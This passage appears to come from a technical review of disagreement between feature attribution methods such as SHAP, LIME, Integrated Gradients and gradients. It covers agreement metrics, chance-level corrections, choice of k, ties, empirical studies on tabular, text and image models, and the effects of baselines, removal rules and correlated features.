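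The crop example shows how differently these measures can behave. Occlusion ranks the features in the order fertiliser, sunlight, rain, irrigation. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros ranks them fertiliser, rain, sunlight, irrigation. Moving the fertiliser baseline to 0.5 changes this ranking to rain, sunlight, irrigation, fertiliser.

| Measure | Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, same baseline | Integrated Gradients, two baselines |
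|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ, all features | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Kendall's tau, all features | 0.67 | 0 |

Two methods that share a baseline can thus agree more closely than two runs of the same method with different baselines. A low agreement score between SHAP and Integrated Gradients may come entirely from their default baselines, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey treat disagreement as informative only when the baselines and other settings match.

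The top-2 measures also miss the most striking change in the second column, fertiliser's move from +0.84 to −0.16. Sign agreement doesn't count this reversal because fertiliser is in only one of the two top-2 lists. The rank measures can't detect a reversed sign either, since they use absolute size. If one explanation were the exact negative of the other, feature agreement and Spearman's ρ would both be 1 and sign agreement would be 0. Anyone who cares about direction has to count sign changes separately, over all features large enough to matter.

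Agreement scores with similar names can use different scales. If two top-k lists share half their features, feature agreement is 0.5, but the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number on either list, is 0.33. A third score, agreement@k, comes from *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023). It averages, over every word that at least one method selects, the fraction of methods that select it. With two methods, it is 0.67 when they share half their words and can't fall below 0.5, even when they share none. The paper ranks words by signed score rather than absolute value, so a word that counts strongly against the prediction never enters the top-k list.

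### What chance alone gives

Two rankings that have nothing to do with each other still overlap. For random orders of d features, and signs as random as coin tosses, the average scores are:

| Measure | Formula | 4 features, k = 2 | 7 features, k = 5 | 44 features, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/d | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 1/d | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | k/2d | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
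| Signed rank agreement | 1/2d | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's ρ, Kendall's tau | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature agreement of 0.5 in the crop example is therefore exactly what we would expect by chance. The Spearman correlation of 0.8 is also weak evidence on its own, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four features give a correlation at least that high.

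The column for seven features applies to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants on which Krishna and colleagues used k = 5. Two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a mean of 0.7 is about what chance would give. The team called a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75% of the features agreed or if the rank correlation was below 0.5. On feature agreement, 11 of every 21 random pairs would score 0.8 or more and so pass the 75% threshold. The same threshold is much harder to reach on rank agreement, where chance gives only 14% on average.

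Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, correct for this with a formula long used for comparing clusterings:

corrected score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

where s is the raw score and π its chance level. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A feature agreement of 0.8 becomes 0.3 with seven features and k = 5, but 0.73 with 44 features and k = 11. Han and Kim warn against reading 0.5 as a natural midpoint. In their own setting, DNA sequences of 512 letters, two random top-20 lists have an average Jaccard index of only 0.02.

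Their main experiment compared attributions with known binding sites in DNA, but scores that compare two attributions also need correcting for chance. Across 268 proteins, differences in binding site length alone made the chance level vary 3.6-fold. For one protein that an earlier study had classed as a failure, the corrected score was the second highest of five.

The formulas in the table assume that every order is equally likely, so they can set the chance level too low. When Han and Kim allowed for binding sites clustering near the middle of each sequence, the chance level for one protein rose from 0.039 to 0.070. Two image methods that both favour the centre of a picture would likewise overlap more than random lists, regardless of what the model relies on.

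Agreement between methods can seem to improve when it is compared with the wrong chance level. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested whether methods agree better on phrases than on single words, since one method may pick "the" and another "ships" in the same phrase. Average agreement@k rose from 0.61 for words to 0.69 for phrases, against chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, so the margin over chance seemed to grow from 0.07 to 0.12. But those chance levels were calculated for four selected words per sentence, and some of the methods were selecting about seven. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens also report baselines made by shuffling each method's own scores, which keeps the number of selected words realistic. These baselines average about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, so the margin is about 0.03 in both cases.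 Integrated Gradients agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of itself.

Shuffling is the easiest way to get a chance level when no formula fits, and a few hundred shuffles take almost no computing time because the model doesn't have to be rerun. But it tests only whether two explanations are related at all. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter reference for repeated runs of SHAP, which should agree much more closely than that. They start from one shared ranking and draw two disturbed copies of it. Each pair of features that is out of order relative to the shared ranking multiplies a copy's probability by a factor q between 0.3 and 0.5. The average distance between such copies measures how much two lightly scrambled versions of the same list would differ. They chose q to match the variation they observed, and they describe the result as a yardstick, not a significance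 test.

### Choosing k

Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of features, so a large k can make any two methods look consistent. A small k makes the score depend on a single place in the ranking. In the crop example, the two comparisons tie at k = 2. At k = 1, feature agreement is 1 for the two methods and 0 for the two baselines, and at k = 3 it is 1 for the methods and 0.67 for the baselines.

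Researchers have used 1, 2, 5, 10 or a quarter of the average sentence length for k, often with little justification. A sensible starting value is the number of features the reader of the explanation will see, fixed before anyone looks at the scores. If that number is more than about half of all features, as with 5 out of 7, feature agreement does little to distinguish good matches from poor ones, and a smaller k or a measure over the whole ranking is more useful. Reporting results for two or three values of k, each with the agreement expected by chance, guards against a lucky choice.

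Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues use, does not require choosing a single k. It averages the overlap of the two lists at every depth, from the top feature alone to the full ranking, with the most weight on the top. The user must still choose how fast the weights shrink with depth.

Another option is to let k vary. A fixed k may cut between two nearly equal scores, or include words with scores close to zero just to fill the list. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues proposed selecting each word whose score is higher than both neighbours' and above the sentence average. Looking for these peaks makes sense for text, where neighbouring words belong together, but not for a loan file, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. They later found that a threshold at the average of the positive scores was safer, because it kept k close to the number of words that people highlight, about four,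 and raised every method above its shuffled baseline.

### Near-ties and exact ties

Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores, so tiny differences can make similar explanations appear to disagree. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example of a film review, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods give "great" the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. Each gives the other six words scores of 0.01 to 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43, although the explanations look alike. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in which most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet tau averaged 0.01.

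Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and ignores differences of scale. It gives 0.99 for the review, but nearly all of that figure comes from the word "great". Without it, the correlation across the other six words is −1. Because Pearson's correlation mostly reflects the largest scores, it suits readers who want only the main reason for a prediction but misleads those who also need the second and third.

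They also found that Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than Kendall's tau on their models, and took this as a sign that near-ties were lowering tau. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a tau of about 0.30 even if near-ties have no special effect. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a tau of 0.31 for one pair of methods.

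A better remedy is to check whether the gap between two features is larger than the noise. Methods that sample can be run several times, and features treated as tied if their order changes between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP explanations could be close in raw values and still differ in their top three features, as would happen if the features' scores were close. Exact methods have no noise, so the user has to decide how large a difference matters. Integrated Gradients scores rain 0.067 higher than sunlight for a predicted yield of 2.44, and a user who considers that difference too small to matter can treat the two features as tied.

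Ties need a suitable formula. One version of Kendall's coefficient, tau-b, which *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) uses, adjusts the denominator for them:

τ_b = (p − q) / √[(p + q + t)(p + q + u)]

Here p is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, q is the number in opposite orders, and t and u are the numbers of pairs tied only in one ranking and only in the other. If rain and sunlight tie under Integrated Gradients, its agreement with occlusion rises from 0.67 to 0.91. Krishna and colleagues also define a softer rank agreement, which gives a shared feature partial credit based on how many places apart its two ranks are. At k = 3, this raises the score for the same comparison from 0.33 to 0.78.

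Exact ties can make a score depend on the software. In the crop example, the gradient gives both rain and irrigation 0, so which of them is in the top three depends on how the program sorts. Pairwise rank agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, can also depend on the order in which the data lists tied features, because it checks only whether the first feature of a pair is more important than the second. The agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients is 4/6 if rain is listed before irrigation and 5/6 if irrigation is listed first. Zeros are common in text and images, so a careful comparison states how it handles them, including whether a zero matches a positive sign.

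### Reporting the spread

Researchers usually calculate an agreement score for each prediction and then average the scores over the test data, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. A mean feature agreement of 0.5 at k = 2 could come from a model where the two explanations share one of their top two features on every prediction, or from one where they share both on half the predictions and neither on the rest. These cases are very different for someone who has to explain a single refused loan.

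Han and Kim found that their overlap scores for individual DNA sequences were mostly close to 0 or close to 1, with few near the mean, and they advise reading the mean together with the share of sequences above 0.5. A small standard error doesn't rule out wide variation between scores, because it measures how precisely researchers know the mean. With the 1,198 test cases that Krishna and colleagues used for COMPAS, a standard error of 0.01 is compatible with a standard deviation of about 0.35 between defendants.

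A histogram shows the spread best. If there is only room for numbers, the median and quartiles help, along with the share of predictions at or below the chance level, the share where the top feature differs, and the share where an important feature changes sign. Hwang and colleagues similarly report the percentage of comparisons beyond a reference threshold.

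## How often methods agree on the same model

Krishna and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying six methods to models of tables, news text and photographs: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. These make 15 pairs. Several of the methods rely on sampling, so the team raised each sample size until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 2,000 samples for the tables and 500 for the text. The remaining disagreement should therefore come from the methods and their settings, with little from random noise.

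### Court and loan records

The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features about each defendant, and German Credit, with 20 features about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The team trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and two tree-based models on each dataset. Trees have no gradients, so all 15 comparisons were possible only for the logistic regression and the neural network.

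The four gradient methods fell into two groups. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, for every model, measure and value of k. Every pair with one method from each group disagreed strongly. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, a division that Higgs and colleagues also found in their network for the Lorenz-63 system.

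People also notice this split. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of COMPAS explanations, using one defendant for each pair of methods. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, while everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed. Across all pairs, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree".

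On several COMPAS defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation (10 in the preprint, 14 in the 2024 journal version). Nearly any pair can therefore conflict badly on someone, which matters to that person, but the count doesn't measure how often pairs typically conflict. The test set had 1,198 defendants, so two methods could rank the features in much the same order for most people and still reverse it for a few dozen.

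Rank agreement on COMPAS also fell as k grew. Chance can't explain the drop, because random rankings would give one match in seven at any k. The methods agreed more on the first few places than on the later ones, which is somewhat reassuring for a reader who only wants the main reason for a prediction.

### News text and photographs

The text model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. It sorted sentences from news articles into four topics with 91% accuracy. The features were words, about 44 per sentence, and the team compared each method's top 11 (k = 11). Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods usually put different words in at least nine out of ten of those positions. Random rankings would give about 0.02.

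Feature agreement was higher. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with 25% expected by chance, although the same two methods disagreed strongly on the court and loan data. The gradient methods generally correlated well with one another on this model, though Integrated Gradients did so least. KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods, with an average agreement of 0.11 in the journal version, compared with 0.27 for LIME.

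For photographs, Krishna and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 1,449 pictures. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on regions that people had outlined in advance, and the two methods nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, of 0.82. They compared the gradient methods pixel by pixel and found almost no agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the other gradient pairs agreed about as little, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, which had agreed reliably on tabular data.

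Feature size may account for the contrast, as the team suggests, but the comparison also changed the methods, so it can't separate the two effects. The match between LIME and KernelSHAP also has a simpler explanation. Outlines of whole objects divide a photograph into only a few regions. Five regions, for example, can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the team's 100 altered copies of each picture would cover nearly all of them. Both methods would then fit a weighted sum to almost the same results, differing only in the weight they give each copy.

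### Two generations of text classifier

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared methods on a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads in both directions, and DistilBERT, a compact transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained each network three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 examples per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so they left those two pairs out of their averages. Kendall's tau averaged 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, when 50 would be expected by chance.

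Averaging their published correlations by dataset gives a more uneven picture:

| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is this film review positive? | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 0.23 | 0.06 |

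On the BiLSTM, methods agreed fairly well when the model classified the sentiment of a review, which a few strong words tend to decide, and much less when it compared two texts. On DistilBERT, they agreed poorly on every task.

The two versions of SHAP agreed poorly on DistilBERT, with a tau of 0.04 to 0.18, even though both are meant to approximate the same Shapley values. Each agreed much better with the method it builds on, with a tau of about 0.5. Other researchers have shown that attention flow, which traces attention through the layers, is also a Shapley value, but its tau with the SHAP methods was only 0.17 across both networks.

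Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT is probably estimation error. Grad-SHAP averages slopes at random points between the baseline and the input. With a single baseline, such as the blank padding token Neely and colleagues used, it is a random estimate of Integrated Gradients. The two methods should therefore agree with enough samples, yet their tau averaged 0.82 on the BiLSTM and 0.48 on DistilBERT. Sampling error can't explain all of the disagreement, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't sample at random and their tau on DistilBERT was only 0.11.

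Near-ties are another possible cause of the disagreement. But *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely and colleagues' longer paper on the same experiments, reports similar results with Pearson's correlation, which is less sensitive to near-ties.

These numbers also weaken Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument that attention weights are not explanations, which rested partly on their weak correlation with gradient and word-removal scores. On DistilBERT, attention had an average tau of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, higher than the 0.11 those methods averaged among themselves. If weak correlation disqualified attention, it would disqualify the other methods too. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement should not be used as a test of quality at all, and this evidence seems to support them.

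### Nouns, determiners and full stops

Kamp and colleagues looked at which words the methods disagree about. They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words, and ran six methods on its 9,842 test examples. In noun phrases such as "the ships", the gradient nearly always picked the noun. In about half of those cases (899 of 1,951), gradient times input picked the determiner. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the top four words chosen by gradient times input and by two versions of Integrated Gradients. Every example ends in a full stop whatever the right answer is, so the model is unlikely to rely on it.

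Agreement was generally low, except between LIME and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding groups of words. Their agreement@k was 0.78, which for two lists of equal length corresponds to sharing about 70% of the selected words. No other pair exceeded 0.68, which corresponds to sharing roughly half.

In the previous study, by contrast, Neely and colleagues found a tau of only 0.11 between LIME and Grad-SHAP on nearly the same task, with the same type of network. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the difference in results makes sense if agreement depends on how the methods probe the model. LIME and Partition SHAP both delete words and rerun the model, whereas Grad-SHAP uses gradients.

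### Summaries of news articles

A user of a summariser may want to know which sentences of the article it drew on. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (also called Grad-SHAP) on two transformers that write summaries. They used 500 articles for each model and scored each sentence by adding up the scores of its words.

With BART, on BBC articles from the XSum dataset, the rank correlation between attention and DeepLIFT was 0.64. LIME agreed least with the other methods, at 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. With PEGASUS, on longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT was only 0.38, and the closest pair was attention and Gradient SHAP at 0.44. Attention and DeepLIFT had the greatest overlap in top sentences on both datasets, so the paper's claim that they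 agree best on both is correct by that measure, but not by rank correlation for PEGASUS.

Aswani and Shetty blame the lower agreement on the length of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. But PEGASUS is also a different model trained in a different way, which could also explain the lower agreement.

### Which pairs agree

No pair of methods agreed well everywhere:

| Pair | Best result | Worst result |
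|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Strong on court and loan records | Little or none over pixels |
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | Strong on court and loan records | No better than shuffled scores on DistilBERT |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | ρ of 0.90 over image regions | Probably low on news text, where KernelSHAP averaged 0.11 with the other five methods |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | Tau of 0.97 on the BiLSTM (SST-2) | Tau of 0.39 on DistilBERT (SNLI) |
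| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | Tau of 0.81 on the BiLSTM (SST-2) | Tau of 0.04 on DistilBERT (SST-2) |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | ρ of 0.64 on BART | Tau of 0.09 on the BiLSTM (Quora) |

Most of the pairs that agree best perform nearly the same calculation, at least on the model in question, so we learn little from their agreement. The exception is attention and DeepLIFT, which have little in common but agreed closely on BART. Their results were nearly unrelated elsewhere, and nobody has explained why BART should be different.

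Gradient times input is a quick substitute for Integrated Gradients in the COMPAS results (second row), but using it that way on a transformer would be badly misleading. The substitution works when the model's slopes hardly change between the baseline and the input, so it depends on the model.

### More features, or larger ones

Krishna and colleagues suspected that methods disagree more as the number of features grows. Methods agreed less on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven, and even less on news text. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20.

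They then ran a better test, described in an appendix. It added two tables, one about forest cover with 54 features and one about gas sensors with 128, and used rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. They saw no drastic change from seven features to 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated substantially less with the other methods on the largest table. One would expect more features to make these two in particular less reliable, because they have to estimate every feature's effect from a limited number of altered inputs.

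In the two film datasets in the table of text classifiers, too, the number of features seems to affect agreement much less than the raw scores suggest. IMDb reviews run to as many as 240 words or word pieces and SST-2 examples are single sentences, but agreement was practically the same on both datasets for both networks.

The evidence on larger features is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, avoids the flaw in the photograph comparison by keeping the methods fixed. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP correlated only weakly within most channels (the separate signals from each sensor), but they agreed very strongly when the researchers ranked the channels by overall relevance. Only a few channels had clearly different ranks. Adding up many scores lets small differences cancel out, so two methods may be interchangeable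 for deciding which sensors a model relies on but still conflict over the details of one patient's signal.

Regrouping the text helped much less. Kamp and colleagues found more agreement when they moved from words to phrases, but most of that gain disappears after accounting for a realistic level of chance agreement. Aswani and Shetty divided each article into groups of sentences with related meanings and explained each group separately. Overlap among the top four sentences rose sharply, from 0.33 to 0.67 for attention and Gradient SHAP on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. But two methods are far more likely to pick the same four sentences from a short passage than from a whole article. Rank correlation, which isn't inflated by shorter passages in this way, did not improve, and for attention and DeepLIFT on BART it fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

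### Does complexity raise disagreement?

Krishna and colleagues also suggest that methods disagree more as models become more complex. They reason that a complicated model is harder to approximate, so each method is more likely to get it wrong in its own way.

For some pairs of methods, agreement must depend on model complexity, because the two methods give identical results on linear models and can differ only on nonlinear ones. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so SmoothGrad equals the gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros equals gradient times input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this as a sanity check and reports that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are identical, with a rank correlation of 1, on a linear classifier that takes internal features of the language model GPT-2 small as input.

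The measurements on tabular data add little to this. Disagreement was "similar or stronger" for the neural network compared with the logistic regression, but this result is imprecise and comes from two small models of about equal accuracy (73% and 75% on COMPAS). Only LIME and KernelSHAP could run on the tree models, and they disagreed about as much on one type of tree model as on the other.

The fall in tau from 0.43 on the BiLSTM to 0.11 on DistilBERT is much stronger evidence. But the two networks differ in many ways besides complexity, including how they were trained and how they take in pairs of sentences. Complexity also can't explain why agreement on the BiLSTM ranged from 0.22 to 0.66 between tasks. Average agreement with attention hardly changed, with a tau of 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT.

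The suggestion is therefore right for methods that coincide on simple models, but it has little bearing on the others. The gradient and gradient times input can conflict even on a linear model with two features, and simplifying the model will not resolve that conflict. The reasoning behind the suggestion is also too pessimistic, because more disagreement on complex models need not mean more error. When a model is nonlinear, the slope at the input can differ from the average slope along a path, so two methods can each compute one of these correctly and still disagree.

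### Why there is no single agreement rate

No single figure can describe how often attribution methods agree, because the average depends too much on which pairs of methods are included. Neely and colleagues left out two pairs in which a SHAP method is compared with the method it builds on. Including them would have raised the average for DistilBERT from 0.11 to 0.19. A study that included more pairs of closely related methods would report more agreement for the same model.

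Sarpong and Commey say Krishna and colleagues found median rank correlations below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues' paper gives no such median. The figure may come from that paper's cut-off for a non-trivial disagreement, which is also 0.5.

Some of the low figures above might rise if the methods used the same settings. Most comparisons run each method with one baseline and one removal rule, often the default, and these differ between methods. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that changing the baseline can make a relevant feature irrelevant.

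The models are also small and old. All the networks behind the agreement rates in this section have well under a billion parameters, far fewer than the language models people use today. Recent papers have not measured agreement on these larger models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP, but it again uses DistilBERT on SST-2, and the comparison is mostly by eye. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) studies eight models that generate text, using seven prompts. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, and the paper is mainly about a new attribution score rather than how often existing methods agree.

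Agreement might be lower still on a large model, but this is a guess. The drop from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT suggests it would be, but BART is larger than DistilBERT and produced one of the highest correlations between unrelated methods. Anyone who needs a rate for a large language model will have to measure it on that model, with the methods and settings they intend to use.

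## Finding the cause of a conflict

Suppose SHAP ranks income first for a refused loan and Integrated Gradients ranks age first. The difference may come from the settings, from too few samples, or from something in the model. Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for telling these apart, which comes down to four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output score and use the same features.
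2. Check that both use the same baseline and the same removal rule.
3. Compare each method with a larger run of itself, to see how much of the difference is sampling error.
4. Call the conflict substantive only if it survives the first three steps.

A mismatch at an early step makes the later steps pointless, since more sampling won't reconcile two methods that explain different outputs. Many reported conflicts can be explained at an early step. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that the plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed.

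### The output and the features

People explain at least two outputs of a classifier, the probability and the raw score (the log-odds) that the model converts into a probability. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of default are 3, which is a probability of 0.95. High debt contributes +2 to the log-odds, and a long job history contributes −2.5. Occlusion on the log-odds therefore ranks job history first. Occlusion on the probability ranks debt first, because removing the debt lowers the prediction from 0.95 to 0.73, while removing the job history raises it only from 0.95 to nearly 1. Debt's score is about five times as large as job history's. The plain gradient would rank the features the same way for both outputs, because with two classes the conversion multiplies every slope by the same number.

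Two methods can score different features even when both start from the same data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME, uses a dataset whose 12 features become 106 columns once the categories are encoded as numbers. If one method scores the columns and another scores the original features, their lists can't be compared directly. The same problem arises with pixels and image regions, or with words and pieces of words.

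Rerunning both methods on the same feature groups is more reliable than adding up the scores of the features in each group. In the crop example, the Shapley values of rain and irrigation add up to the score that water gets as a single feature, but their occlusion scores add up to only half that score. Even Shapley values are safe to add only when the group doesn't interact with features outside it.

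### The baseline

SHAP usually compares an input with a background dataset, while Integrated Gradients uses a single baseline. To make these match, the user can give SHAP a background that contains only the Integrated Gradients baseline, or average Integrated Gradients results over runs that use each row of SHAP's background as the baseline. If the conflict disappears, the difference in baselines caused it.

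In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright argue that this is the usual cause. They simulated data in which the outcome was the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise, so they knew each feature's true effect in every case. They then trained neural networks on the data, repeating each setting 200 times, and measured how well each method's scores for a feature tracked that feature's true effects across 1,000 test cases.

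When Koenen and Wright centred the continuous features on zero and gave each category its own column, most methods tracked the true effects and largely agreed with one another. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that weights positive and negative relevance differently. Gradient times input also did poorly on nonlinear effects. Without centring, methods with a baseline of zero became less accurate and less stable as the effects grew more complex. Using each feature's mean as the baseline largely fixed this for the methods that allow a choice of baseline. They conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines".

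Two methods can agree by their measure and still conflict on a single prediction. Suppose a feature has a slope of 1 and an average of 2, and one person's value is 2.5. The feature's contribution is 2.5 if measured from zero and 0.5 if measured from the average. The two scores differ by 2 for every person, so they correlate perfectly across people, but that difference can move the feature from the top of one person's ranking to the bottom.

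The simulations don't support the word "mainly", though. The simulated data had no correlated features or interactions, which are two other major causes of conflict, so few causes besides the baseline remained. The simulations show that baselines alone can produce a lot of disagreement between methods that otherwise match, but not how much of the disagreement on real data comes from baselines.

Another of their simulations had 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and tested how well each method could identify those ten. The plain gradient, which had been among the worst at tracking contributions, was nearly perfect for linear effects and categories. A method can therefore be very good at detecting whether the model uses a feature even if it is poor at estimating how much that feature contributed to a prediction.

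### The removal rule

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) show in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* how much the removal rule alone can change an explanation. They trained one network to find flooded areas in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from 11 floods, and explained it with one occlusion-style method. The method replaces a patch of the image and records how the predicted probability of water changes in the rest of the area the network marked as water. They varied only the patches and their replacements.

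They tried five replacements:

| Replacement for the patch | What the explanations looked like |
|---|---|
| The darkest value in the data | Land seemed to matter most in every type of scene |
| The average value of land | Water supported the prediction in some scenes and counted against it in others |
| A random value based on the surroundings | Similar to the land average, but more varied |
| A patch from another image | Similar to the land average, with a sharper contrast between land and water |
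| The same pixels, shuffled | Shorelines stood out |

Water looks dark in radar images, so replacing a patch of land with the darkest value adds something that looks like a pond. A large change in the prediction may then reflect the new pond rather than the loss of useful evidence. When the researchers removed the regions that these explanations ranked highest, the network still detected the water fairly well, and its performance collapsed only when they began removing the water itself.

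The middle three replacements gave similar results largely because they insert much the same thing, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Because most of the dataset is land, a random nearby value or a random patch is usually more land.

The largest patches, which covered a sixteenth of the image, also got higher scores than small ones simply because they changed more of the input. A narrow river could get a different score from a large square that included its banks than from a patch that followed its outline.

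The study covers one network and one task, and the task is unusually awkward because any replacement has to look like either water or land. The network treated even random noise as water. Still, the study exposes a gap in the second step of the protocol, which makes two methods comparable by giving them the same removal rule. The methods may then agree on an explanation that mostly reflects a bad replacement. Schlegel and Hänsch found no replacement that was more faithful in general, so users have to consider how their own model would treat each one.

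### When features are correlated

The choice between drawing absent features independently and drawing them to fit the features still present causes conflicts even in the simplest models. Take f = a, a model that ignores its second feature, b. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is a = 1, b = 1. The Shapley calculation needs the average prediction for each set of present features:

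| Features present | Absent features drawn independently | Absent features drawn to fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If the draws are independent, knowing b doesn't help predict a, so the average prediction stays at 0. If the draws have to fit b = 1, they average 0.9, because people with a high b tend to have a high a.

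With independent draws, a gets 1 and b gets 0 in either order. With draws that fit, the order matters. If a comes first, it adds 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, it adds 0.9 and a adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b.

The unused feature can even get the higher score. For an input of a = 1 and b = 2, the draws of a that fit b average 1.8, and the same calculation gives 0.1 to a and 0.9 to b, the unused feature. With independent draws, the scores are still 1 for a and 0 for b.

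Both sets of numbers are exact Shapley values, but they measure different things. Independent draws show which features the model uses in its calculation. Changing b alone would never change the prediction, so b's value is zero. Draws that fit the known feature values show how much each feature reveals about the prediction. Someone who knew only b could predict the output quite well, so b gets some of the credit. Papers call the first version marginal or interventional, and the second conditional or observational.

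Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the purpose. In their first example, a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, in order, to the population average and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the ranking from independent draws. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's score under independent draws equals the change in log-odds when the feature moves to the average. The example still shows why this version suits an applicant who wants to know which inputs drive the bank's model.

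In their second example, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Explaining the model with draws that fit the data recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because it gave some credit to genes that the model had dropped. They could also share the credit by using independent draws to explain a different type of linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A user who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

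The case for crediting unused features is strongest in audits. If a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps postcode, the model may still depend on ethnicity indirectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) links this argument to redlining and describes a long-running debate about whether indirect influence should count. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a model much like f = a to argue that crediting an unused feature is misleading.

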